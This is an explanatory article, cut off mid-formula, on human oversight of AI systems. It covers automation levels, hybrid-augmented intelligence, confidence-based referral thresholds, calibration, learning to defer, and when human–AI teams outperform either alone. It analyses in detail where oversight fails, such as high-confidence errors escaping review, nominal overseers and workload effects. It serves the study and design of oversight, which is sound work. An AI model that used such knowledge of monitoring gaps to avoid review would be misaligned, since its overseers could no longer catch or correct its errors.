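# Humans in the loop: hybrid enhanced intelligence and brain-machine collaboration in the oversight of AI

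## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

A human in the loop is a person who must judge or approve individual cases before an automated system's output takes effect. The term came from work on remotely operated machines, aircraft and weapons, where engineers had to decide how much a computer should control. Companies and regulators now apply it to AI systems in medicine, finance and transport, and they give safety and performance as reasons for including a person. People may catch the machine's mistakes, and because people and machines are good at different things, they may do better together than either would alone. Advocates often cite both reasons together, but a system can achieve one of these goals without the other.

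Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) illustrate their account of human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* with a case like the following. A patient arrives at an emergency department after a fall and has a CT scan of the head to check for fresh bleeding inside the skull. An AI tool analyses the images, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or an emergency doctor looks at the flags and the images and decides, under time pressure, whether to treat. The risks are a missed bleed, a late diagnosis and unnecessary treatment.

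The radiologist is in the loop if hospital rules forbid anyone to act on the tool's finding until she has signed it. She is on the loop if the tool itself alerts the surgical team whenever the probability passes a threshold, while she watches the alerts and can cancel one. "On the loop" usually means that a person could intervene but does not have to, as Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanwashing*. "Over the loop" has no settled meaning, but it is most useful for a person who follows no single case and governs the system as a whole, by setting the threshold, auditing past diagnoses, or watching for drift (a change in the tool's accuracy over time). Gaube and colleagues give the auditing to a senior radiologist and the watch for drift to a clinical safety officer. People are out of the loop if the tool's output takes effect and nobody who could stop it sees it in time.

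Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, also describe an operator as "out of the loop" when they are formally in charge but have lost track of what the system is doing. A radiologist who signs every report can still be out of the loop in this sense.

### Scales of automation

Decades ago, engineers graded ways of keeping a human in the loop. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied undersea vehicles and mechanical arms that people operate from a distance. Divers were reaching the limit of how deep they could work, and nobody knew how to build a robot for jobs that differed every time. The compromise was supervisory control, in which a computer runs the machine by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it, reprograms it or takes over. In one laboratory system of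 the time, an operator taught a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut and let it repeat the routine alone, but could take control at once by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button.

In the control of a robot arm, the loop is literal. Sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to the arm, and the arm's movement changes what the sensors detect. A person can be part of that circuit. Wilson and colleagues cite a diagram by Sheridan's group as perhaps one of the earliest to show such a loop, and they object to using the metaphor for AI decision systems, which have no such circuit. A radiologist's verdict, for example, goes to the doctor treating the patient, and no instruction returns to the scanner. They are right that the loop is missing, but the main problem with the term is its vagueness, and stating what the person may do, and by when, removes much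 of it.

The ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank began is one such statement. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in 2000, and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, reproduced their version in a paper on automation in aviation. The table below puts the scale in plain words, with today's terms in the right-hand column. The borders between the positions are rough.

| Level | What the computer does | The person's position |
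| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | Does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop, if the action is reversible |
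| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Mostly out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program selects that | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Selects and carries out every action without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is small but important because it reverses what happens when the person does nothing. A distracted radiologist delays a diagnosis at level 5 but lets a wrong one through at level 6.

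Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. In the head-scan case, the analysis may be highly automated while the decision stays with the radiologist, but a single label such as "human in the loop" does not show which functions are automated. If the tool also sorts the queue of waiting scans, a bleed it rates as unlikely may wait for hours before anyone looks, and the delay harms the patient even though the radiologist approves every report.

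Most practitioners want fewer than ten levels. MITRE mentions aircraft operators who distinguish three: flying by hand, flying with the autopilot for short periods, and leaving the autopilot and the flight management computer engaged for hours. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has a more basic objection to the single line from manual to automatic. He argues that more automation need not mean less human control, and treats the two as separate axes. A digital camera, for example, automates focus and exposure while the photographer still controls the picture. The objection holds for tools that someone directs, but it helps less with oversight, because an overseer has limited time and attention and the system produces decisions whether or not anyone is looking.

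### From symbiosis to hybrid enhanced intelligence

The hope that people and computers would do better together is older than the scales. Licklider (1960) took the title of *Man-Computer Symbiosis* from biology, where symbiosis means two unlike organisms living in close union. Computer users at the time wrote out a complete problem, handed it over and waited. Licklider imagined a commander directing a battle this way, spending a day with a programmer and then waiting a week for 47 seconds of calculation, and remarked that the battle would be over before the second step of planning began. He wanted computers to help people formulate problems as well as solve them, and to work fast enough to take part in decisions as they arose.

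In 1957 Licklider kept a record of his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, by finding data, calculating and plotting graphs. On this evidence, which he admitted was slight, he proposed that computers do the clerical work while people set goals, form hypotheses, choose criteria and judge results. People would also handle very unlikely situations because, he observed, their combined probability is often too large to neglect.

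That remains one of the best arguments for keeping a person near an automated system, provided that the person can still recognise the rare case. The rest of Licklider's division of labour has held up less well. He expected computers to have "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching, which is the work that the head-scan tool does.

In many large systems, Licklider wrote, human operators did whatever engineers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". He did not count this as symbiosis. Two decades later, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the spread of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". An overseer who spends the day approving outputs that are nearly always correct has a job much closer to this than to the partnership Licklider hoped for. Licklider also thought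 that even symbiosis would be temporary. He conceded that machines might in time outdo the human brain at most of its work, after an interim which he said could last 15 years, or perhaps 10, or 500.

Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, contrasts Licklider with Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer whose 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* treated the computer as one part of a system for improving a person's abilities. In Tong's account, Licklider wanted a teammate and Engelbart wanted a tool. But Licklider's partnership was less equal than this suggests, because he had people set the goals and evaluate the machine's contributions. Tong more convincingly criticizes later writers for using "augmented", "symbiotic" and "hybrid" intelligence sometimes as synonyms and sometimes as opposites.

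The Chinese research programme added another term, hybrid-augmented intelligence. Zheng Nanning, an engineer at Xi'an Jiaotong University, and his co-authors gave an influential account of it early in 2017 in *Hybrid-augmented intelligence* (Zheng, Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2017). The paper starts from the premise that human problems are too uncertain and open-ended for machines ever to replace people completely, however intelligent the machines become. It argues that AI systems should therefore incorporate either people or models of how people think, and it defines a form of hybrid-augmented intelligence for each. In the human-in-the-loop form, a person is a working part of the system and, for example, gives a further judgement when the computer has low confidence in its result. In the form based on cognitive computing, engineers build models of human cognition, including intuitive reasoning,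 causal understanding and memory, into a machine-learning system.

Zheng and colleagues expect the combination of human and machine to achieve "1 + 1 > 2", and they hold that human participation avoids the risk of losing control of AI. Neither claim follows from the definitions, because a person can take part in a system without improving its results, or without being able to stop it. The claim about control cannot apply to the cognitive-computing form, because no human needs to be present once engineers have built the model of human thinking. The starting premise is also open to doubt, since Licklider, who was just as keen on partnership, had assumed the opposite about the long run.

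The programme's description of itself has changed little. *Human–Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence* (2026), a book chapter from Xi'an Jiaotong and Zhejiang universities, keeps the two categories, calls the second "brain-inspired", and defines hybrid augmented intelligence as a human–machine system "stronger than human or machine alone". This makes the hoped-for result part of the definition. Many systems that include a person may turn out weaker than the machine alone, and the definition would exclude them.

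The idea became national policy within months of the 2017 paper, when China's State Council released its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* that July. The plan, in DigiChina's English *Full Translation* (2017), lists "hybrid and enhanced intelligence" third among eight basic theories for research. Under that heading, it calls for work on systems where "the human is in the loop" and on strengthening behaviour through human–machine symbiosis and "brain-machine coordination". The last of these is brain-machine collaboration, joint work in which signals measured from a person's brain are an input to the machine or to the joint decision. A later list of platforms to build includes "human-in-the-loop" driving brains for vehicles and intelligent security platforms for nuclear power.

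In these lists, the human in the loop is mainly a way to make machines more capable. The plan sets a target of hybrid systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". It mentions safe and controllable AI elsewhere, but the passages on hybrid intelligence do not explain how including a person would make AI safe and controllable.

The programme has several names in English. DigiChina's translators alone use "hybrid enhanced intelligence", "hybrid and enhanced intelligence" and "blended and enhanced intelligence", while Zheng and colleagues translate 混合-增强智能 as "hybrid-augmented intelligence". 增强 can mean enhance, strengthen or augment, so the variants refer to the same idea.

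### Four jobs under one name

In everyday use "human in the loop" covers at least four jobs, and they protect the patient in the scanner to very different degrees.

Many machine-learning researchers take "human in the loop" to mean that people label training data. Radiologists, for example, mark the bleeds in many old scans, and engineers train the model on those labels. Tong describes the cycle in which human feedback improves a model, and a version called active learning that needs less labelling because an algorithm selects the most ambiguous examples and experts label only those. Wilson and colleagues accept that such training is a loop, but add that nobody designed it to provide oversight. The labelling may have improved the tool, but the labellers cannot correct its mistakes about today's patient.

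A radiologist who decides referred cases has more power over the outcome. The tool decides the clear scans and refers the uncertain ones to her, so she is in the loop only for the scans she receives. The value of this arrangement depends on whether the tool is uncertain about the scans it would get wrong, because she never sees a bleed that it misses with high confidence.

Requiring a person to approve each action closes that gap but takes more time, because every output waits until the person agrees to it. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, work the same way when they pause for a person's approval before deleting a file or making a payment.

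In monitoring, the system acts by itself while a person watches for trouble. Strictly, the person is "on the loop" rather than in it, though product descriptions often blur the distinction. The monitor has to notice a problem unprompted and act before the harm is done, which is much harder than answering a question on a screen.

### What oversight is for

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight by its purpose, which avoids much of the argument over the human's position in the loop. Their paper came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It describes oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective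 to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

A nurse who happens to notice an odd result helps the patient, but she is not an overseer, because nobody gave her the task or trained her for it. Someone who sees an error but lacks the authority or means to correct it cannot intervene, whatever their job title. If a radiologist checks every scan carefully but patients are harmed just as often as they would be without the checks, the oversight is ineffective.

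Effective oversight can have three aims, each more demanding than the last. Handover means that a person takes over when the system fails or can't handle a case, such as during an outage or when images are too blurred to analyse. That person must know the state of the case at that moment. Error detection means recognising that an output is wrong even though the system appears to be working, and deciding whether to override it. This depends on whether the error is detectable, how skilled the overseer is, and whether the available intervention works. Synergy means that the overseer corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, well enough that the person and the AI together outperform either alone.

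Researchers separate synergy from a weaker result, augmentation. Let H be the performance of the person alone, A that of the AI alone and T that of the two together, all on the same cases and by the same measure. Then

- augmentation means T > H;
- synergy means T > max(H, A).

A radiologist working alone might classify 85 of 100 scans correctly, a tool working alone 92, and the two together 89. The pair shows augmentation, because it gets four more right than the radiologist alone, but not synergy, because it gets three fewer right than the tool alone. A hospital that compares the pair with its old practice will report an improvement, but one that is deciding whether it needs the radiologist at all will see that the tool is more accurate without her.

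Zheng and colleagues' "1 + 1 > 2" cannot be literally true for a score like this, since 85 and 92 already add up to more than 100. The sensible reading is a claim of synergy, which can be tested.

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of harm. If the pair's 11 errors are all false alarms and the tool's 8 are all missed bleeds, patients may well be safer with the pair. Oversight can therefore reduce harm without synergy, and a gain in average accuracy does not by itself show that oversight has made anyone safer.

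Human oversight can also do damage. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers may introduce errors and biases, and that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. Wilson and colleagues compare the loose use of "human in the loop" to greenwashing, where a company's language makes its products look kinder to the environment than they are. They draw on Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, who argued in 2022 that oversight policies assume, without examination, that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that such policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the results. If Green is right, a nominal overseer can be worse than none, because an institution reassured by the overseer's presence deploys a system it would otherwise have rejected. An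 assessment of any particular arrangement should therefore establish whether the human's presence reduces harm or only appears to.

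## How does a system decide which cases to hand to a person?

Most systems that refer cases to people rely on a confidence score. The machine scores each output, and a person receives the cases that score below a threshold. Zheng and colleagues drew this arrangement as a loop in their 2017 account of human-in-the-loop systems. Referral saves a great deal of work because the person sees only a fraction of the cases.

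### The referral loop

In the head-scan case, engineers first train a model on labelled scans. For each new patient, the model predicts "bleed" or "no bleed" and computes a confidence score, usually the probability it assigns to the more likely answer. If the score is above the threshold, the prediction takes effect. Otherwise, the system refers the scan to a radiologist, whose verdict settles the case. Engineers use the verdict as a label to update the model, and add it to a knowledge base, the system's store of facts and past decisions. Later scans of that kind should then get better predictions and higher scores.

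The labels returned to the model this way are a skewed sample because they come only from low-confidence cases, so the update cannot correct mistakes the model makes with high confidence. Engineers also treat the radiologist's verdict as the truth, so when she is wrong, they train the model on her error.

### Where to set the threshold

C. K. Chow published the standard rule in 1970. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs c, and the reviewer is always right. Let p be the model's probability for its top answer, and assume for now that this probability is accurate. A model that decides alone is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. A referral costs c whatever the answer turns out to be. Referral is therefore cheaper when

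1 − p > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c.

With c = 0.2, the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the model decides alone only when p is above 0.8, and it treats 0.88 and 0.96 the same. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju write the threshold as 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. If a review costs $5 and an error $100, the system should refer every case where p is below 95%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the review cost vary from case to case. A scan that takes a minute to read should have a higher threshold than one for which the radiologist must track down old records.

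Giving every error the same penalty is often too crude for medicine. Suppose a missed bleed has a penalty of 20, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.2, and the tool gives a scan a 3% chance of showing a bleed. The tool is 97% confident in "no bleed", but that answer has an expected penalty of 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, three times that of a review, so the system should refer the scan. Where people cannot agree on the penalties, designers may instead choose the threshold that meets a target error rate, as *LoMASA* (2026) does for a sales assistant that passes its remaining uncertain cases to a person.

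Reviewers make mistakes too. If the person has a probability h of being wrong on a given case, a referral costs h + c, and the system should refer only when

1 − p > h + c.

Suppose the tool is 80% confident about a scan and c is 0.05. A radiologist who gets such scans right 90% of the time should see it, because the tool's estimated chance of error, 0.20, is more than the radiologist's 0.10 plus c, but one who gets them right 80% of the time should not. If c were zero, the system would refer a case when the model's top probability is no higher than the person's chance of being right, a rule that Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove optimal in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. With several possible reviewers, each has an expected error and a fee, and the case should go to the option with the lowest total, as *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*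 (2026) sets out.

### Checking the confidence score

This assumes that p is a true probability. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if someone knows these probabilities exactly, which never happens in practice. Designers can, however, test calibration, which is how closely a tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated tool is right on about 90% of the scans for which it states 90% confidence.

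Engineers check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy by testing it on cases with known answers that it did not train on. They sort the cases into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share the model got right. If the model gave 1,000 scans a confidence of 90% and was right on 820, it is overconfident by eight percentage points at that level. The Brier score condenses the comparison into one number, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with full confidence scores 1, and a wrong answer at 50% scores 0.25.

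Engineers often correct this with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single constant before turning them into probabilities. They fit the constant on held-out cases. A constant above 1 makes every probability less extreme but doesn't change the model's top-ranked answer.

A system needs more than good average calibration to decide which cases to refer. A tool that is right 92% of the time and reports 92% confidence on every scan is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence score can't be used to choose which scans to refer. Overestimates and underestimates can also cancel out in an average. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from the referral behaviour of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, that its estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high depending on the kind of case.

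A confidence score that works on one subject may fail on another. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had two small language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as the score. On school mathematics problems, the smaller model's score was close to calibrated. On multiple-choice medical questions, accuracy barely changed with the score until all 20 answers agreed, and even then the models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A threshold would have passed these unanimous wrong answers without review.

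### What referral catches and what it misses

Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases and gets 92% of them right, which leaves 800 errors. The system accepts the model's answers for the 8,500 cases with the highest confidence, which include 340 of the errors, and refers the other 1,500, which include 460. A reviewer then decides the referred cases from scratch.

| | Model alone | Reviewer 85% accurate on referred cases | Reviewer 65% accurate on referred cases |
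| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in the 8,500 confident cases | 340 | 340 | 340 |
| Errors in the 1,500 referred cases | 460 | 225 | 525 |
| Total errors | 800 | 565 | 865 |

The more accurate reviewer removes 235 errors in 1,500 reviews, or one error for about every 6.4 reviews. Using this reviewer is worthwhile if an error costs more than 6.4 times as much as a review. The less accurate reviewer makes the system worse than the model alone, because this reviewer gets only 65% of the referred cases right, while the model gets 69%.

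With the better reviewer, 60% of the remaining errors are in cases that no person saw, so further training for the reviewer would not fix them. Even a perfect reviewer would correct only 57.5% of the AI's wrong outputs. A higher threshold would send more of these errors to the reviewer, but only one in 25 of the confident cases contains an error, so each extra correction would take many more reviews.

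The referred cases also would not show that the tool had become less accurate on the confident ones. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the tool's error rate on confident scans doubles from 4% to 8% while its confidence scores stay the same. The radiologist's queue would look the same, but 680 errors would pass without review instead of 340. A model is calibrated for a particular stream of cases, and its calibration can fail when the stream changes. To notice, the hospital would need labels for some of the confident cases. A random sample of 200 would contain about 8 errors before the change and 16 after it, which is enough to give some warning.

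The reviewer's accuracy also needs to be measured on the cases the system refers. A radiologist who reads 95% of ordinary scans correctly may do much worse once the tool has removed the easy ones. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of educational assessment, found that the confidence of small language models tracked how difficult people judged the cases to be. When the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for people, referral sends people the work they are worst at. Referral helps most when the person knows something the machine does not, such as the patient's history.

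### Learning the rule from the person's record

The rule for fallible reviewers requires h, the person's chance of error on each case, which can't be obtained from the model's confidence scores. A method called learning to defer estimates h from the person's past decisions. In 2018, David Madras and his co-authors proposed training the model and the referral rule together, with the person's errors included in the training objective. Mozannar and Sontag found that their own implementation of this approach learned never to refer any cases in one image-classification test, because the model's measured loss kept shrinking during training while the person's stayed fixed.

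Their alternative starts with an ordinary classifier, which has one output for each possible answer, and adds one more output for "defer". The training data record the right answer y and the person's answer m for each case. If q is the share of the total weight that the network puts on an output, the loss for a case is

−log q(y) − [1 if m = y, otherwise 0] × log q(defer).

The first term is the usual penalty for putting too little weight on the right answer. The second applies only when the person was right, and pushes weight towards "defer". After training, the system hands a case to a person if "defer" scores at least as high as every possible answer. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss leads to the optimal rule.

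A simpler method trains one model to do the task and another to predict when the person will be right, then compares their confidence. But the first model cannot adapt to the person. If the radiologist is excellent on adults and weak on infants, and most of the data comes from adults, a model trained for the best average result will concentrate on adults, where she needs no help. In simulations with two such groups, joint training beat the separate method by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only when Mozannar and Sontag changed the loss so that the model was not trained to give the right answer in cases the person already got right. With the standard loss, the two methods tied. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) reports that other researchers later showed the standard loss can miss a perfect division of labour when the model is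 too simple.

A test with labels from real people gave a smaller gain. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average annotator of everyday images by drawing from many people's answers, and this annotator was right 95.2% of the time. With learned referral, the model decided 52% of the images with 99.2% accuracy, and the whole system reached 96.3%. A system that compared separate confidence scores reached 95.1%. The results for learned referral imply that the annotator was right on only about 93% of the referred images, two points below the average for all images, so the referred images were harder for people as well.

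Referral can also change how errors are spread across groups. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, a classifier for hate speech and offensive language had a false positive rate 0.23 higher for tweets in African-American English than for others. Adding a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups, with tweets referred by separate confidence scores, raised the gap to 0.45. Joint training did not significantly narrow it. A system can therefore be unfair even when its reviewer is fair, because the threshold determines whose cases the reviewer sees.

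Learning to defer requires a record of the person's answers, which is expensive to collect, although *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that training can work with far fewer queries to experts. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most methods also learn from one person's past decisions and then stay fixed. In a hospital with a changing rota, such a system would choose which cases to hand over based on the record of someone who may not be on duty.

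### When reviewers are busy or tired

Chow's rule gives every review the same fixed penalty, but in a real department each referral also delays the cases behind it. Saketos and colleagues include this delay in the calculation. In their simulations, an error carried a penalty of 1, a review 0.25, and each round that a case spent waiting 0.03, while reviewers finished a case in about one round out of three. The waiting penalty lowers the confidence threshold for referral from 75% to at most about 69% under their formula, and the best threshold falls further as the backlog grows. When the queue is full, the system accepts its own answer on every case. An uncertain scan that a radiologist would read on a quiet morning might therefore go through unread on a busy night, which minimises the total penalty but would be hard to defend to the patient.

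If a few lucky early results make the model look reliable at some confidence level, the system stops referring cases at that level and never collects the labels that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm therefore assumes the lowest accuracy compatible with the evidence so far, which leads it to refer more cases until it has enough labels. On the medical questions, a policy that treated the raw confidence score as the probability of a correct answer incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of this algorithm. However, the simulated experts were always right, so the results provide little evidence about fallible ones.

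In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) model a reviewer who tires. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when a typical day's load was 50. Their simulated reviewer improves briefly, then gets worse as referrals accumulate. On images of colon tissue, accuracy falls from a peak of 90–100% towards 60–70%. A referral policy that tracked the reviewer's workload beat earlier methods at every division of work they tested. But Zhang and colleagues chose the fatigue curves themselves, and their simulated reviewer is as accurate on hard images as on easy ones, so the experiment leaves out the possibility that referral selects the cases a person is most likely to get wrong.

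### Language models that refer cases

Engineers can get a confidence score from a language model by reading the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, comparing its repeated answers to the same question, or asking it how sure it is. Asking is the easiest and needs no access to the model's internals, but the reply is only more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence rather than how often they are right when they do.

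The evidence mostly supports this suspicion. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The problem persists in larger models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several had worse Brier scores than a baseline of calibrated random guessing.

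A separate model can often produce a better confidence score. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes one that gave some answers less than a 1% chance of being right when the original model had stated 100% confidence, and all of those answers were wrong. But in the paper's helpdesk example, reviewers who started with the lowest-scored answers had to check 79% of all answers to bring the system to 95% accuracy, so referral saved little labour.

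Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained such a score for content moderation. It combines answer probabilities, stated confidence, and flags that the language model raises when the evidence or the policy is unclear. For GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, a threshold on the top probability sent 339 texts to people, while the learned score sent 148. Bachar and colleagues put the cost at $138 for the threshold and $38 for the learned score, against $127 for trusting the model every time. The $38 cannot be the full cost, because the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80 at their stated prices. Their formula counts the benefit twice, by deducting the cost of every error caught and also charging for every error missed. The learned score looks better than the simple threshold, but the real saving over no review is probably small. On a second dataset, of short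 videos, it brought no saving for some models.

Designers of AI agents often let the language model decide whether to act or escalate to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, none of them among the strongest commercial systems, on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for the case at hand, and estimated the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100%, meaning that they would escalate most cases even if the rule were perfectly accurate. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold, so an organisation that swaps one model for another may unintentionally change how many cases its reviewers see.

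Instructions helped some models. When an error cost four times as much as a review, the right threshold was 75%. With those costs, GPT-5-mini chose correctly in 65% of cases by default and in 87% when the prompt stated the costs and the model had more room to reason. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on worked examples of the cost calculation, and it then chose correctly in nearly every case, even on a task it had not trained on. But the prompt had supplied the accuracy figure, so the model only had to do arithmetic. When the researchers removed the figure, the model made one up and chose correctly in about 84% of cases.

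## When can a person and a machine together beat either alone?

With referral, either the machine or the person decides each case. In many other arrangements, both judge the same case and must produce one final answer. To achieve synergy, which means beating the better of the two, the person and the machine must make mistakes on different cases, and the joint process must include a way to tell which of them to believe when they disagree.

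Suppose a radiologist and a tool each read the same 100 head scans, and each gets 90 right. The table compares the results if they make the same errors and if their errors are independent.

| | Same errors: AI right | Same errors: AI wrong | Independent errors: AI right | Independent errors: AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person right | 90 | 0 | 81 | 9 |
| Person wrong | 0 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

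If a radiologist and an AI tool each read 90 of 100 scans correctly, the benefit of combining their answers depends on whether they make the same errors. If they do, they never disagree, and no way of combining their answers gets more than 90 scans right. If their errors are independent, on average they disagree on 18 scans and at least one of them is right on 99. Settling the 18 disputed scans by coin toss would get 9 of them right on average, for a total of 90 again. To do better, whoever settles the disputes needs some indication of which answer is right, such as the radiologist's confidence or the knowledge that the tool does badly on infants.

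How much human and machine errors differ varies widely between tasks. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on general forecasting questions and 0.22 on predicting the results of social science experiments (1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together). Some of the 0.96 is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who called it unlikely errs in the same direction. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts that told the model to disagree or to look for what people had missed. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative. In that case, combining the human and model forecasts gave an error 6.5% lower than the best use of the human forecasts alone.

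Training may work better than prompting. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) trained models to focus on cases that people find hard. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, they report that the resulting teams of people and machines beat either alone in one scientific and one medical task.

### How good must an overseer be?

For a yes/no decision, the overseer's side of this reduces to a short formula. Let a be the AI's accuracy. The overseer's catch rate h is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that they correct, and the false override rate f is the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly change. The final answers that are right consist of the correct outputs left alone, a(1 − f), and the wrong outputs put right, (1 − a)h. The joint accuracy is therefore

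T = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h.

This is higher than a only when (1 − a)h > af, which is the same as

h/f > a/(1 − a).

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct, which are 9 for an AI with 90% accuracy and 49 for one with 98%.

An overseer who catches half of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 5% of its correct outputs has an h/f of 10. If the AI is 90% accurate, then out of 1,000 cases the overseer fixes 50 errors and spoils 45 correct answers, which raises accuracy to 90.5%. If the AI is 98% accurate, the same overseer fixes 10 errors and spoils 49 correct answers, which lowers accuracy to 94.1% and nearly triples the number of errors, from 20 to 59.

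A more accurate AI therefore needs a more discriminating overseer. An overseer who catches half of the 98% accurate AI's errors can wrongly change only about 1% of its correct outputs before the pair does worse than the AI alone. This is an awkward requirement because, as *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) observes, much of the reason for building AI systems is to make better decisions than human experts do.

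The overseer could also avoid doing damage by intervening less often, but they would then contribute little. Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to monitoring, separates how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones (sensitivity) from how much evidence they need before acting (the criterion). If the evidence follows two overlapping bell curves, as the theory usually assumes, the overseer in the example could choose the best criterion for each AI. They would catch about 30% of the 90% AI's errors, raising accuracy to 91.6%, but only 6% of the 98% AI's errors, raising accuracy to 98.05%.

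Outside influences also affect where people set their criterion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the design of a decision aid can shift the criterion without changing overall accuracy, and found that expertise did not prevent this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models acting as overseers, proposes that a more detailed account of the AI's steps gives the overseer more to verify, and so leads it to reject more correct work.

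Referral makes the condition easier to meet by lowering a, the model's accuracy on the cases the overseer reviews. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the model was right on 69% of the referred cases, so its odds of being right were only 2.3, compared with 24 on the confident cases. An overseer with an h/f of 10 would improve results on the referred cases but worsen them on the confident ones.

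The formula weights every error equally. If correcting an error has benefit B and spoiling a right answer does harm C, the requirement becomes h/f > [a/(1 − a)] × (C/B). The overseer who spoils 49 answers while fixing 10 is still worth having if each fix matters more than 4.9 times as much as each spoiled answer. That could easily be true if the fixes catch missed bleeds and the spoiled answers lead only to a second scan.

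When there are more than two options, rejecting a wrong answer doesn't identify the right one, so h should count only the cases that end up right. But Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) note in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a person and an AI that exchange information may settle on an answer that neither first proposed.

The formula also leaves out deterrence and accountability. Developers may test a tool more carefully if they know a radiologist will see its mistakes, and patients may want someone who can explain a decision and answer for it. A hospital could reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy for these benefits, but it should know how large the loss is.

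### Combining judgements by calculation

An overseer has to mentally weigh the AI's answer against their own. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) used a statistical model to combine the two answers instead. In the experiment, 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks sorted the same photographs and gave a probability for every category. Neither side saw the other's answers. From photographs with known answers, the model estimated how accurate each side was, how strongly their scores were correlated, and how much weight to give a rating of "high". It then calculated the most probable category for each new photograph.

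The mathematics shows how much correlation matters. In simplified notation, let s₁ and s₂ be the strength of the evidence from two judges, each measured against the same amount of noise, and let ρ be the correlation between their scores. The strength of the best combination is

r = √[(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂) / (1 − ρ²)],

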